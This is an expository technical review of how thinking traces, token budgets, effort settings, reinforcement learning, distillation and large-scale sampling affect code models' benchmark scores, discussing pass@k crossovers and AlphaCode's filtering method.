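By a strict test, 94% of overflowing outputs contained a loop. OLMo3-7B had the lowest share, at 62%, and the other models ranged from 85% to 100%. In contrast, 99% of the outputs that used more than 16,000 tokens for thinking and still produced an answer contained no loop. To detect loops, the team took the last 64 characters of a trace, found their nearest earlier occurrence, and treated the distance between the two as the length of a possible cycle. They then followed the pattern backwards until it broke, and counted a loop only if the repeated stretch covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

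Greedy decoding may have made the loops more common, because it has no randomness to break a repeating pattern. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports a small test of this with Qwen3.5-4B on 20 easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 16 of the 20 outputs hit the limit, 11 of them while repeating a single sentence. With the developer's recommended sampling settings, 15 still hit the limit, and the five that finished were all correct. Sampling made almost no difference to the number of unfinished outputs, at least at this limit and for this small model. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops these models, recommends sampling over greedy decoding for its 235-billion-parameter thinking model, but still advises users that a penalty on repeated words can reduce endless repetition.

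The 32,000-token limit matters too. Twist and colleagues chose it as a generous allowance for interactive use, but developers often allow much more when they report their own scores. Qwen, for example, allows 81,920 on coding tasks. A higher limit would let some of the long traces that were still making progress finish, but it would do little for those stuck in a loop.

### Forcing the model to stop

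If a model fails only because it never stops thinking, making it stop should recover some of the lost score. Twist and colleagues tested this by setting thinking budgets from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000. When a model reached its budget, the software inserted the marker that ends thinking, and the model had to answer from what it had worked out so far. A budget of zero is the same as turning thinking off.

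For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens of thinking and then levelled off. CodeReason-7B gained the most from having its thinking cut off. At its best token budget, its average pass@1 over the six settings was almost 20 points higher than with unrestricted thinking. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also scored higher with a limit than without one, while the two larger Qwen models matched or slightly exceeded their unrestricted scores. OpenReason-7B scored highest with no thinking.

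CodeReason-7B's thinking helped it considerably, but overflows partly cancelled out the benefit in the ordinary on/off comparison. An evaluator who saw only that comparison could wrongly conclude that its thinking was useless. The 20-point figure is an upper estimate, however, because the team picked each model's best budget after seeing the scores.

The best budget also depended on the task. On contest problems, four of the models, including the two larger Qwen models, often kept improving as the budget grew. On CRUXEval, the Qwen models made most of their gains within the first few thousand tokens.

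Asking models to think less worked less reliably. The team tried four added instructions, including a request for brevity and an explicit limit of 8,000 thinking tokens. An instruction to consider only a few key aspects, such as inputs and edge cases, cut Qwen3-8B's overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% at similar accuracy. The same instruction and the request for brevity lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which had little overflow to begin with, by 17 to 19 points. The explicit limit had a substantial effect only on OLMo3-7B, whose share of traces longer than 8,000 tokens fell from 36% to 22%. Every instruction made OpenReason-7B overflow more often.

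### Tokens per correct answer

Thinking can raise a model's score and still use many tokens per correct program. Twist and colleagues measure this by dividing all the tokens a model generates by the number of its correct answers. On a single benchmark, this equals the mean output length divided by pass@1, so a model can become more efficient by writing less or by answering correctly more often.

| Model | Setting | Mean output tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
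|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking on | about 11,000 | about 32,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | 1,900 | 8,100 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Thinking on | about 15,000 | about 300,000 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Best forced stop | 7,900 | 61,000 |

Llama-R1-8B's 300,000 per correct answer is the average of six figures, one calculated for each setting. A benchmark on which the model almost never succeeds has a very high figure and dominates the average. The result is therefore far above the roughly 52,000 obtained by dividing 15,000 by the model's average pass@1 of about 29%.

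All three Qwen models used the fewest tokens per correct answer with thinking off, even though they solved far more of the hard problems with thinking on. For the other four models, the best forced stop used far fewer tokens per correct answer than unrestricted thinking. A user with a fixed token budget might therefore prefer several short attempts to one long one, but that also depends on pass@k.

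### Scores by effort level

Many newer models offer several levels of thinking between off and unlimited. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, gives scores in three modes for two models, Flash (284 billion parameters) and Pro (1.6 trillion).

| Benchmark | Model | Thinking off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | Flash | 55.2% | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | Pro | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
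| Codeforces rating | Flash | n/a | 2816 | 3052 |
| Codeforces rating | Pro | n/a | 2919 | 3206 |
| SWE-bench Verified, resolved | Flash | 73.7% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, resolved | Pro | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

On LiveCodeBench, turning thinking on added about 33 points to both Pro and Flash. Pro is more than five times the size of Flash but led it by less than two points in the same mode, so thinking added far more than model size did. Raising the thinking effort from High to Max added only three or four points, partly because few unsolved problems remained. The extra effort still helped on harder contests, where Flash's Codeforces rating rose 236 points from High to Max. DeepSeek estimated these ratings from 114 problems in 14 top-division contests. By the Elo formula, Flash at Max would finish ahead of Flash at High in about four contests out of five.

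Thinking added much less on SWE-bench Verified, between five and seven points. There the model works as an agent for up to 500 steps. It runs commands, reads the results, and can correct itself from them whether or not it writes a thinking trace.

The three modes differ in more than the amount of thinking. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for each mode, with different context windows and length penalties, then distilled its specialists into one model. The Max mode also adds a prompt that tells the model to be extremely thorough. In the tests, the model had a context window of 8,000 tokens with thinking off, 128,000 at High and 384,000 at Max. The 8,000-token window was probably large enough for most direct answers, since the earlier DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 1,000 tokens on contest problems, but it may have cut off a few.

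DeepSeek's next model has a finer control. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an effort setting b from 1 to 100, which the user puts in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, each answer loses some reward for the length of its trace:

length penalty = min{C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm}, where k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min)/τ).

Here ℓ is the number of thinking tokens, L_norm is a reference length, C_max is the largest deduction allowed, b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, and k₀ and τ set how strong the penalty is and how quickly it fades. The penalty shrinks exponentially as the effort level b rises, so it is large for long traces at low effort and small at high effort. Training compares each answer only with other answers at the same effort level.

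Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the model's average pass@1 on eight reasoning benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, from 67.1% to 76.3%. It also used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens of the maximum setting. These results start at low effort, so they don't include the large gain from no thinking to some thinking.

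More effort does not always help. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 tasks that involve building a video game. The model completed 7 at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum, while its average thinking per task rose from 37,699 tokens to 138,232 and then 189,210. The difference between 19 and 18 is too small to mean anything, but the model completed no more games at maximum effort than at high, despite using about 51,000 more tokens per task.

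The size of a model's context window can matter as much as its effort setting. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* trained Qwen3-14B further on 24,000 programming problems and tested it on 454 LiveCodeBench problems. The same trained weights had a pass@1 of 63.35% with a context window of 40,960 tokens and 67.87% with 81,920 tokens. Most of the reported 7.08-point gain over Qwen3-14B therefore appeared only when the window doubled. Nous Research lists Qwen3-14B at 60.79% for both window sizes, which may be one measurement printed twice, so Qwen3-14B might also have gained from the larger window.

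The model's training explains why a larger window mattered so much. Nous Research did not penalize answers that ran past the limit, and the model's answers soon grew to fill the window, wrong answers more than correct ones. The larger window raised pass@1 by 4.5 points, but pass@8 fell slightly, from 79.52% to 78.41%. The extra room seems to have let the model finish more reliably on problems it could already solve at least once in eight tries.

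### Is thinking off a fair stand-in for a standard model?

The gap between a model's scores with thinking on and off shows how much thinking adds only if the model answers directly as well as it could. A model trained mostly to think might be unusually bad at answering directly, in which case its score with thinking off would be too low and the gap would overstate what thinking adds.

Qwen's releases seem at first to confirm this. The original Qwen3-235B was a hybrid model with both modes. In July 2025 Alibaba replaced it with two separate models, saying that training them separately would give the best possible quality (ActuIA reprints the post in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*). Qwen reports scores for all four versions on LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025. The table also includes the IQuest-Coder-V1 family, for which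 Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained separate instruct and thinking models from the same starting model at each size (*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, 2026).

| Family | Direct answer | Thinking | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, one hybrid model | 32.9% | 55.7% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, separate models (July 2025) | 51.8% | 74.1% | 22.3 |
| IQuest-Coder 7B, separate models | 24.6% | 36.6% | 12.0 |
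| IQuest-Coder 14B, separate models | 40.0% | 66.3% | 26.3 |
| IQuest-Coder 40B, separate models | 46.9% | 77.7% | 30.8 |

The separate instruct model beat the hybrid with thinking off by 18.9 points. With thinking on, the hybrid scored 22.8 points higher than with thinking off, but only 3.9 points higher than the instruct model. However, the instruct model was also newer, and much more than its mode had changed. It scored 54.3% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 12.2% for the hybrid with thinking off. The separate thinking model beat the hybrid with thinking on by 18.4 points, almost the same as the instruct model's 18.9-point gain, so the gap between the two modes barely changed. If merging the modes had badly damaged direct answering in particular, separating them should have narrowed the gap.

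Outside testing gives a wider gap of 30 points for the separate models. In the Multi-LCB scores from the previous section, which cover Python problems from the same months, the thinking model almost exactly matches Qwen's own figure, but the instruct model scores eight points below Qwen's figure for it. Direct-answer scores seem to depend more on the test set-up than thinking scores do, and this alone can change the gap by more than the choice between hybrid and separate models did.

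The IQuest models are a better control because each pair shares a starting model. Both kinds of training were substantial, but the thinking model still led by 26 points at 14 billion parameters and 31 at 40 billion. On easier or more practical tasks, the 40-billion-parameter instruct model was usually ahead. It scored 90.2% against the thinking model's 87.8% on the stricter version of HumanEval, and 71.4% against 54.8% on FullStackBench, a set of varied software tasks.

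Evidence from mathematics suggests that the on/off gap can also understate what thinking adds, because hybrid models often still reason with thinking off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off, and found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of them. They then trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each: one only on thinking answers, one only on direct answers, and one on a mixture.

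| Version | MATH500, thinking on | MATH500, thinking off | Mean tokens, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 86.66% | n/a | n/a |
| Direct only | n/a | 53.10% | 430 |
| Hybrid | 86.12% | 77.42% | 2,971 |

On this set of 500 mathematics problems, the hybrid model scored 8.7 points higher with thinking on than off, while the gap between the two single-purpose models was 33.6 points. The hybrid did well with thinking off because it still reasoned in its answers, which were seven times as long as the direct-only model's. The 33.6-point gap probably overstates the advantage of thinking, because the direct-only model scored below the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 59.94%.

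Separate instruct models may also reason in their answers. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the hybrid model Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The hybrid scored 23.33% and the instruct model 63.33%, but the instruct model wrote almost 10,000 tokens per answer and has no short-answer mode. The team warns against comparing the two directly because they were trained differently.

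The same paper tests whether a hybrid's off mode can improve while its thinking mode stays the same. It gives each layer two copies of one component, one for each mode, so that training on thinking answers cannot overwrite what the other copy has learned. Compared with a conventional hybrid trained on the same data, this raised Qwen3-4B's AIME24 score with thinking off from 35.33% to 44.67% and halved the length of those answers. The score with thinking on stayed at about 60%, so the gap between the two modes shrank from about 25 points to about 16.

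## Does training add new ability or make old ability more reliable?

How much a model gains from thinking depends on its training. Most recent recipes for contest programming first distill a stronger model's reasoning traces, then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Either stage can raise pass@1 by teaching the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Because pass@1 rises in both cases, researchers compare pass@k at large k to distinguish them.

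Distillation from a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable, and researchers disagree about whether it also adds ability. The evidence that it does is stronger for code than for mathematics.

### Scores after each stage

Ficek and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Nano-CC after each stage of its contest training. The IOI column gives a share of points, and the other two give pass@1.

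| Stage | LiveCodeBench Pro | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.6% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| After distillation | 70.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 48.5% | 51.0% |

Distillation produced nearly all of the improvement. Reinforcement learning accounted for about 2% of the total gain on LiveCodeBench Pro, 7% on IOI problems and 11% on ICPC problems. Its 0.9-point gain on LiveCodeBench Pro may be partly noise.

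Reinforcement learning came last, so distillation might have taken the easy gains first. To check, the team ran reinforcement learning directly on the starting model. After 30 training steps, its IOI score had risen only from 21.7% to 24.9%. When the same training began after one, two or three passes through the distillation data, the model reached 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7%, respectively.

The two stages used very different amounts of data, however. In distillation, the model made three passes over 1.2 million traces from a much stronger model. Reinforcement learning used 2,847 problems. The model wrote 1,024 programs per step, or about 40,000 by the 39th step, which the team chose as the final version. In this stage, it learned only from its own attempts and a verdict on each.

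Reinforcement learning adds more in other recipes. *X-Coder* (2026) reports on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, then trained with reinforcement learning on synthetic contest tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) distilled the predecessor of Nemotron-Cascade 2 from the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with five rounds of reinforcement learning: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, contest code and software repair. The table gives pass@1 on version 5 of LiveCodeBench.

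| Model | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Coder 7B | 60.3% | 62.9% | 2.6 |
| X-Coder 14B | 64.2% | 67.5% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 59.2% | 74.3% | 15.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B | 66.1% | 77.5% | 11.4 |

After distillation, the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade scored almost nine points below its teacher, for which DeepSeek reports 74.8%. After five rounds of reinforcement learning, it scored above the teacher. Reinforcement learning therefore improved its first attempts beyond what it had learned by imitation. The gain covers all five rounds, including one that used human preferences rather than verifiable rewards.

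The size of the gain also depends on the tests that decide the reward. *CodeContests-O* (2026) compares versions of one 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on four different problem sets. The model scored 25.05% on LiveCodeBench before this training, and the four versions scored 26.5%, 27.1%, 29.6% and 34.6% after it. The team attributes the highest score to better test cases. If wrong programs pass the tests, training rewards them as if they were right.

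### Why reinforcement learning needs an occasional success

A model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm used to train R1, learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If the reward is 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise, and the model solves a problem with probability p, then a group of 16 answers contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

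| Success rate on the problem | Chance that a group of 16 teaches anything |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

A rare success has a strong effect on training when it occurs. If one answer in 16 is correct, the algorithm gives it a weight of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. But if a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, all 16 answers will usually be wrong, and the problem will then have no effect on training.

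Ficek and colleagues think this partly explains their modest gains, because reinforcement learning then works mainly on problems at the edge of what the model can already do. They also point to the length of the answers, which could run to 255,000 tokens. Each received one reward at the end, which doesn't show which step made the program right or wrong.

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when no program passes every test. The reward in *RefineRL* (2026) depends on how many tests, taken in order, a program passes before its first failure. X-Coder's reward is the fraction of tests passed. But partial credit can also reward programs that could never be accepted. On the "Backspace" problem, for example, a program that tries every combination of key presses would earn credit for passing the tests with short strings, even though it is far too slow.

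Reinforcement learning may still add ability, because what a model learns on problems it sometimes solves may carry over to problems it never solved. For example, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained two distilled models with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then drew 128 programs per problem on two versions of LiveCodeBench. Pass@k on code rose at both small and large k, and the trained models solved some programming problems that the distilled models had not. The weaker distilled model gained more.

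### How pass@k curves can cross

Suppose Model A solves each of ten problems with probability 0.3, while Model B solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

| Tries per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 60.0% |

Model B leads by 24 points with one try, but Model A overtakes it at three tries and leads by 37 points after ten. If A is the starting model and B is the same model after reinforcement learning, training has nearly doubled pass@1 but removed the ability to solve four in ten problems.

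A crossover can occur even when the model can still solve every problem. Suppose that training had instead raised the success rate per try to 0.8 on six problems and lowered it to 0.15 on the other four. Pass@1 would again be 54%. The starting model would overtake at the fifth try and lead by 97.2% to 92.1% after ten, but after a hundred tries both models would be above 99.9%. A crossover at moderate k therefore shows only that some problems have become harder for the model. Finding out whether it can still solve them requires many more samples.

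### The case that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues found crossovers like this in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For code, they compared two trained models with their starting models. CodeR1-Zero was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 832 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 programming problems, and DeepCoder-14B was trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The main test was version 5 of LiveCodeBench, with 279 problems from August 2024 to January 2025. They also ran the smaller pair on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. In each case the trained model led at k = 1, and the starting model passed it as k grew.

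They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. To support this, they listed the problems each model had solved at least once. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 23, and the trained model, CodeR1-Zero, solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved. But the two models differed on only five problems, with four lost and one gained after training. If a changed problem were equally likely to be lost or gained, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

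In the mathematics experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1% on held-out competition problems before reinforcement learning.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely fell. Later steps added little to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 more. The loss in pass@256 also varied with the training algorithm. Of the six compared, Reinforce++ finished slightly above the starting model on all three problem sets, with 69.7% on this one. The differences are too small to show a real gain in coverage, but they do show that a large loss is not inevitable.

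Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the starting model assigned to the trained model's answers, which was well within the starting model's usual range. That test used only two mathematics problems, with 16 answers from each model per problem, so it is weak evidence for the general claim that every reasoning path already exists in the starting model.

### Lucky guesses

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached by bad reasoning. In one of their examples, a competition problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the starting model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, made another mistake about where its diagonals cross, and still arrived at the right answer, 480.

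With enough samples, a model is likely to get some answers right by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right once in a thousand tries on average and would have a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 tries. Real models guess better because they can rule out most numbers. A starting model that guesses widely could therefore overtake a trained model at large k without being able to solve more problems.

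To correct for this, Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought). It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Another language model checks the reasoning of each sample three times. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the corrected metric, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier sets, and the trained model did not improve on the starting model on a set with many physics problems.

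The result depends on the model that does the checking. Wen and colleagues inspected doubtful cases by hand, but they acknowledge that training may instead have taught the model to write reasoning whose errors the checker cannot detect. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the reasoning themselves. They looked at the 25 hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On hard AIME problems, they found one for five of the starting model's six and four of the trained model's six. Guessing occurred in these samples, but no more often in the starting model than in the trained one.

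This objection is weak for code, because a program that passes a good set of hidden tests has almost certainly not done so by luck. Both teams accept pass@k as a reliable measure for code. The closest equivalent problem is a weak test suite. Li and colleagues' finding that many accepted programs were wrong matters more at large k, because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Extra tests, like those Yue and colleagues used for HumanEval and MBPP, reduce this problem but may not remove it.

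### Code models that keep their lead

Guessing cannot explain the crossovers in code, so the main reply to them has to come from other code experiments. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on six versions of LiveCodeBench, sampling up to 1,024 programs per problem. The trained model had a clearly higher pass@k on most versions. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead of it up to 1,024 samples on version 6. At large k, Skywork's lead came entirely from medium and hard problems, because both models solved nearly all the easy ones. A benchmark with too many easy problems would therefore hide this kind of gain.

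The same team found no such lead in mathematics for a Skywork model trained from the same distilled starting model, even with the corrected metric. They suggest that distillation had already taught the starting model most of the mathematics that reinforcement learning could, but that it still had much to learn about code from running programs. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it separately.

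These findings conflict with what Yue and colleagues saw in DeepCoder-14B. The choice of starting model does not explain the conflict, since all three models began as distillations of R1, but their training recipes and sizes differ. Reinforcement learning can evidently raise pass@k in code at every k measured, but it does not always do so.

### Token limits and small benchmarks

Part of the disagreement may come from the test set-up. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that scores at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot show whether two curves cross. Yang instead estimates the whole difference curve, with a 95% confidence band that covers all of it. Yang counts a crossover as established only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind at some larger one.

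Yang applied this to four of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems. All four curves crossed visibly, between 25 and 74 samples. Three of the crossings were not statistically significant, and the fourth was narrowly significant only before correcting for the number of tests.

The token limit also affected the result. DeepScaleR-1.5B, made by further training a small model distilled from R1, showed no crossover on 1,000 problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a significant one at 32,000. The starting model writes longer answers, and the 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of them, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's. A tight limit can make reinforcement learning look better than it is, because some of the gain comes only from shorter answers.

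In code, Yang found that a tight token limit can have the opposite effect, making trained models look worse than their starting model. On 542 short Python tasks with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B, which were trained from the same starting model, both beat it at pass@1, and neither showed a significant crossover. When only the limit changed, to 2,000 tokens, half of the starting model's answers hit the limit, as did 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers. The trained models then scored below the starting model at every k up to 64.

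Small benchmarks add to the uncertainty. In Yang's simulations, a mathematics test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples on each had only a 21% chance of detecting ProRL's loss of about one percentage point. A test on 279 problems, like the one Yue and colleagues used for code, can therefore reliably detect only a fairly large loss. Adding problems helps much more than drawing more samples per problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the set.

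### Problems gained and problems lost

Yang tested models on 1,060 new competition problems in mathematics with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and found significant crossovers in two 1.5-billion-parameter models but none in two 7-billion-parameter models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B.

| Model | Gain at k = 1 (points) | Difference at k = 128 (points) | Significant crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
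| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses are much smaller than the gains in pass@1, and a few problems account for them. ProRL-1.5B failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and the crossover disappears when these problems are excluded. Its net loss was about 22 problems, so it must also have solved about 11 that the starting model had not.

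Training can have opposite effects on problems that looked equally hard beforehand. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems they stopped solving after training, the trained models usually finished their reasoning and gave an answer, but more than half of the answers were the same wrong one. On nine of these problems, Yang started ProRL's reasoning with the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, and it still reached the right answer only 17% of the time, so the losses were not just due to a slightly lower chance of starting well.

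This evidence comes from mathematics, where a wrong answer is a single value that a model can repeat. Yang's code experiments also show that training affects equally difficult problems differently, but they do not show whether a programming model similarly repeats one wrong algorithm.

### Distillation at large k

Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation can teach a student model methods that it would never have found by sampling. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled version of the same model. On mathematics problems, the distilled model scored well above its starting model at every k.

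The IOI scores of Nemotron-3-Nano-CC also suggest that training adds new coding ability. Ficek and colleagues report both a single-sample score and a score that keeps the best result on each subtask from 200 samples, which is the IOI's counterpart of pass@200. The starting model earned 130 of 600 points with one sample and 272 with 200. After distillation, the model earned about 280 with one sample, slightly more than the starting model earned with 200. After distillation and reinforcement learning, the 200-sample score reached 461, with reinforcement learning contributing a small part of the gain. More reliable use of old ability cannot easily explain an increase from 272 to 461.

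Yang's controlled experiment compares reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training from one starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four versions with 100 updates of reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems, and a fifth on reference solutions to 1,405 of those problems. Yang then tested them on 3,000 new mathematics problems, with up to 4,096 samples each on the hardest.

At k = 1, the main reinforcement-learning version gained 23 points and the supervised version gained 12. All four reinforcement-learning versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 samples. At 4,096 samples, they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, while the supervised version led it by 24. Only one of the four crossovers met Yang's full criterion, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but the supervised version's lead was significant at every k.

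The choice between the two methods depends partly on how a developer will use the model. In this experiment, reinforcement learning gave the larger gain when the model had one attempt per problem, but supervised training did better when there were thousands of attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. However, the runs were short and the model was small.

### Longer training

Another objection is that the experiments showing a loss stopped too early. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggests that earlier runs trained on a single subject and ended before the model had begun to explore. ProRL reports new reasoning patterns after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on several kinds of task, but also some loss in pass@k.

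Yang's tests partly support this argument. ProRL had the largest gain in pass@1 of the four models in the table above, solved some problems that its starting model had not, and showed no significant crossover on Python tasks at the 8,000-token limit. It still lost more mathematics problems than it gained at k = 128, so long training did not prevent the loss. In the run by Yue and colleagues, which was shorter and used only mathematics, the loss grew with more steps. Nobody in this debate has varied only the length of training on code and measured pass@k at each point.

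Liu (2026) argues theoretically in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) that some loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. Liu treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that it shares across problems. Strategy j has weight w_j and solves problem x with probability q_xj, so the model's chance of solving x is the sum of w_j × q_xj over all strategies. Reinforcement learning multiplies each weight by exp(τ f_j) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here f_j is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ is the amount of training.

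Suppose one strategy always solves seven of ten problems and never the other three, while a second strategy always solves only those three. If the model gives them equal weight, pass@1 is 50% and pass@10 is 99.9%. After training with τ = 5, the first strategy's weight rises from 50% to 88%. Pass@1 increases to 65%, but pass@10 falls to 92% because the model now rarely tries the strategy that solves the other three problems.

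Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any change in the weights that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. For the starting model to overtake the trained model at large k, the success rate must also fall on the hardest problems, which Liu shows happens when only strategies with below-average success can solve them. Without that second condition, the trained model can do worse on some problems and still lead at every k. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can raise pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any problem.

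Programming plausibly fits parts of this description. A language model that has learned to favor dynamic programming might neglect a greedy method that a few problems require. But strategies in code also overlap, since many problems have several acceptable solutions, and nobody has measured how often the conditions hold. The theoretical model also keeps each strategy's success rates fixed during training. It therefore excludes the possibility, argued for by ProRL's developers, that reinforcement learning teaches a model new strategies or makes existing ones work on more problems.

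## How much of a score comes from sampling many programs and choosing among them?

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries benefits in a contest only if something can pick out the correct program. Many well-known competitive programming results come from systems that generate hundreds or thousands of programs per problem and submit only a few, and the gain can be large. For each of 102 Codeforces problems, OpenAI lists how many of o3's 1,162 samples were correct. By those counts, one sample solves 45% of the problems on average, while ten submissions chosen from all the samples solved 72%. The 72% figure is not comparable with another model's pass@1, because the 27-point difference comes from extra samples, a ranking and nine more submissions.

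### How AlphaCode chose ten programs from a million

DeepMind's AlphaCode established the approach of sampling many programs and choosing among them in 2022. Fewer than 1% of its samples passed even the public tests, so Li and colleagues sampled up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. They put random difficulty ratings and technique labels in the prompts to make the programs differ.

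They then ran every program on the public tests and discarded the failures. This removed about 99% of the samples but often left thousands. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passed.

The team then grouped the surviving programs by behaviour, using new inputs from a second model they had trained to write test inputs. The right outputs for these inputs are unknown, but two programs that give the same output on all of them probably do the same thing, so submitting both would waste an attempt. On the "Backspace" problem, for instance, the brute-force program would pass the short public tests but run out of time on a long generated string, and so end up in a different group from the correct programs.

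AlphaCode then submitted one program from each group, up to ten in all, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs produce the same outputs while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways.

| Samples per problem | Solved within 10 submissions (validation problems) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
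| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

Each tenfold increase in samples added between two and six points. Without the public-test filter, extra samples added nothing, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a thousand.

Li and colleagues quote figures for OpenAI's Codex on APPS, an older problem set, that show the effect of filtering. One sample per problem solved 4.1% of the introductory problems. Drawing a thousand samples, filtering them on the public tests and submitting one that passed solved 22.8%. Submitting all thousand would have solved 25.0%, so filtering achieved almost 90% of the possible gain. But the hidden tests in APPS accept many wrong programs, which probably inflates the two larger figures most.

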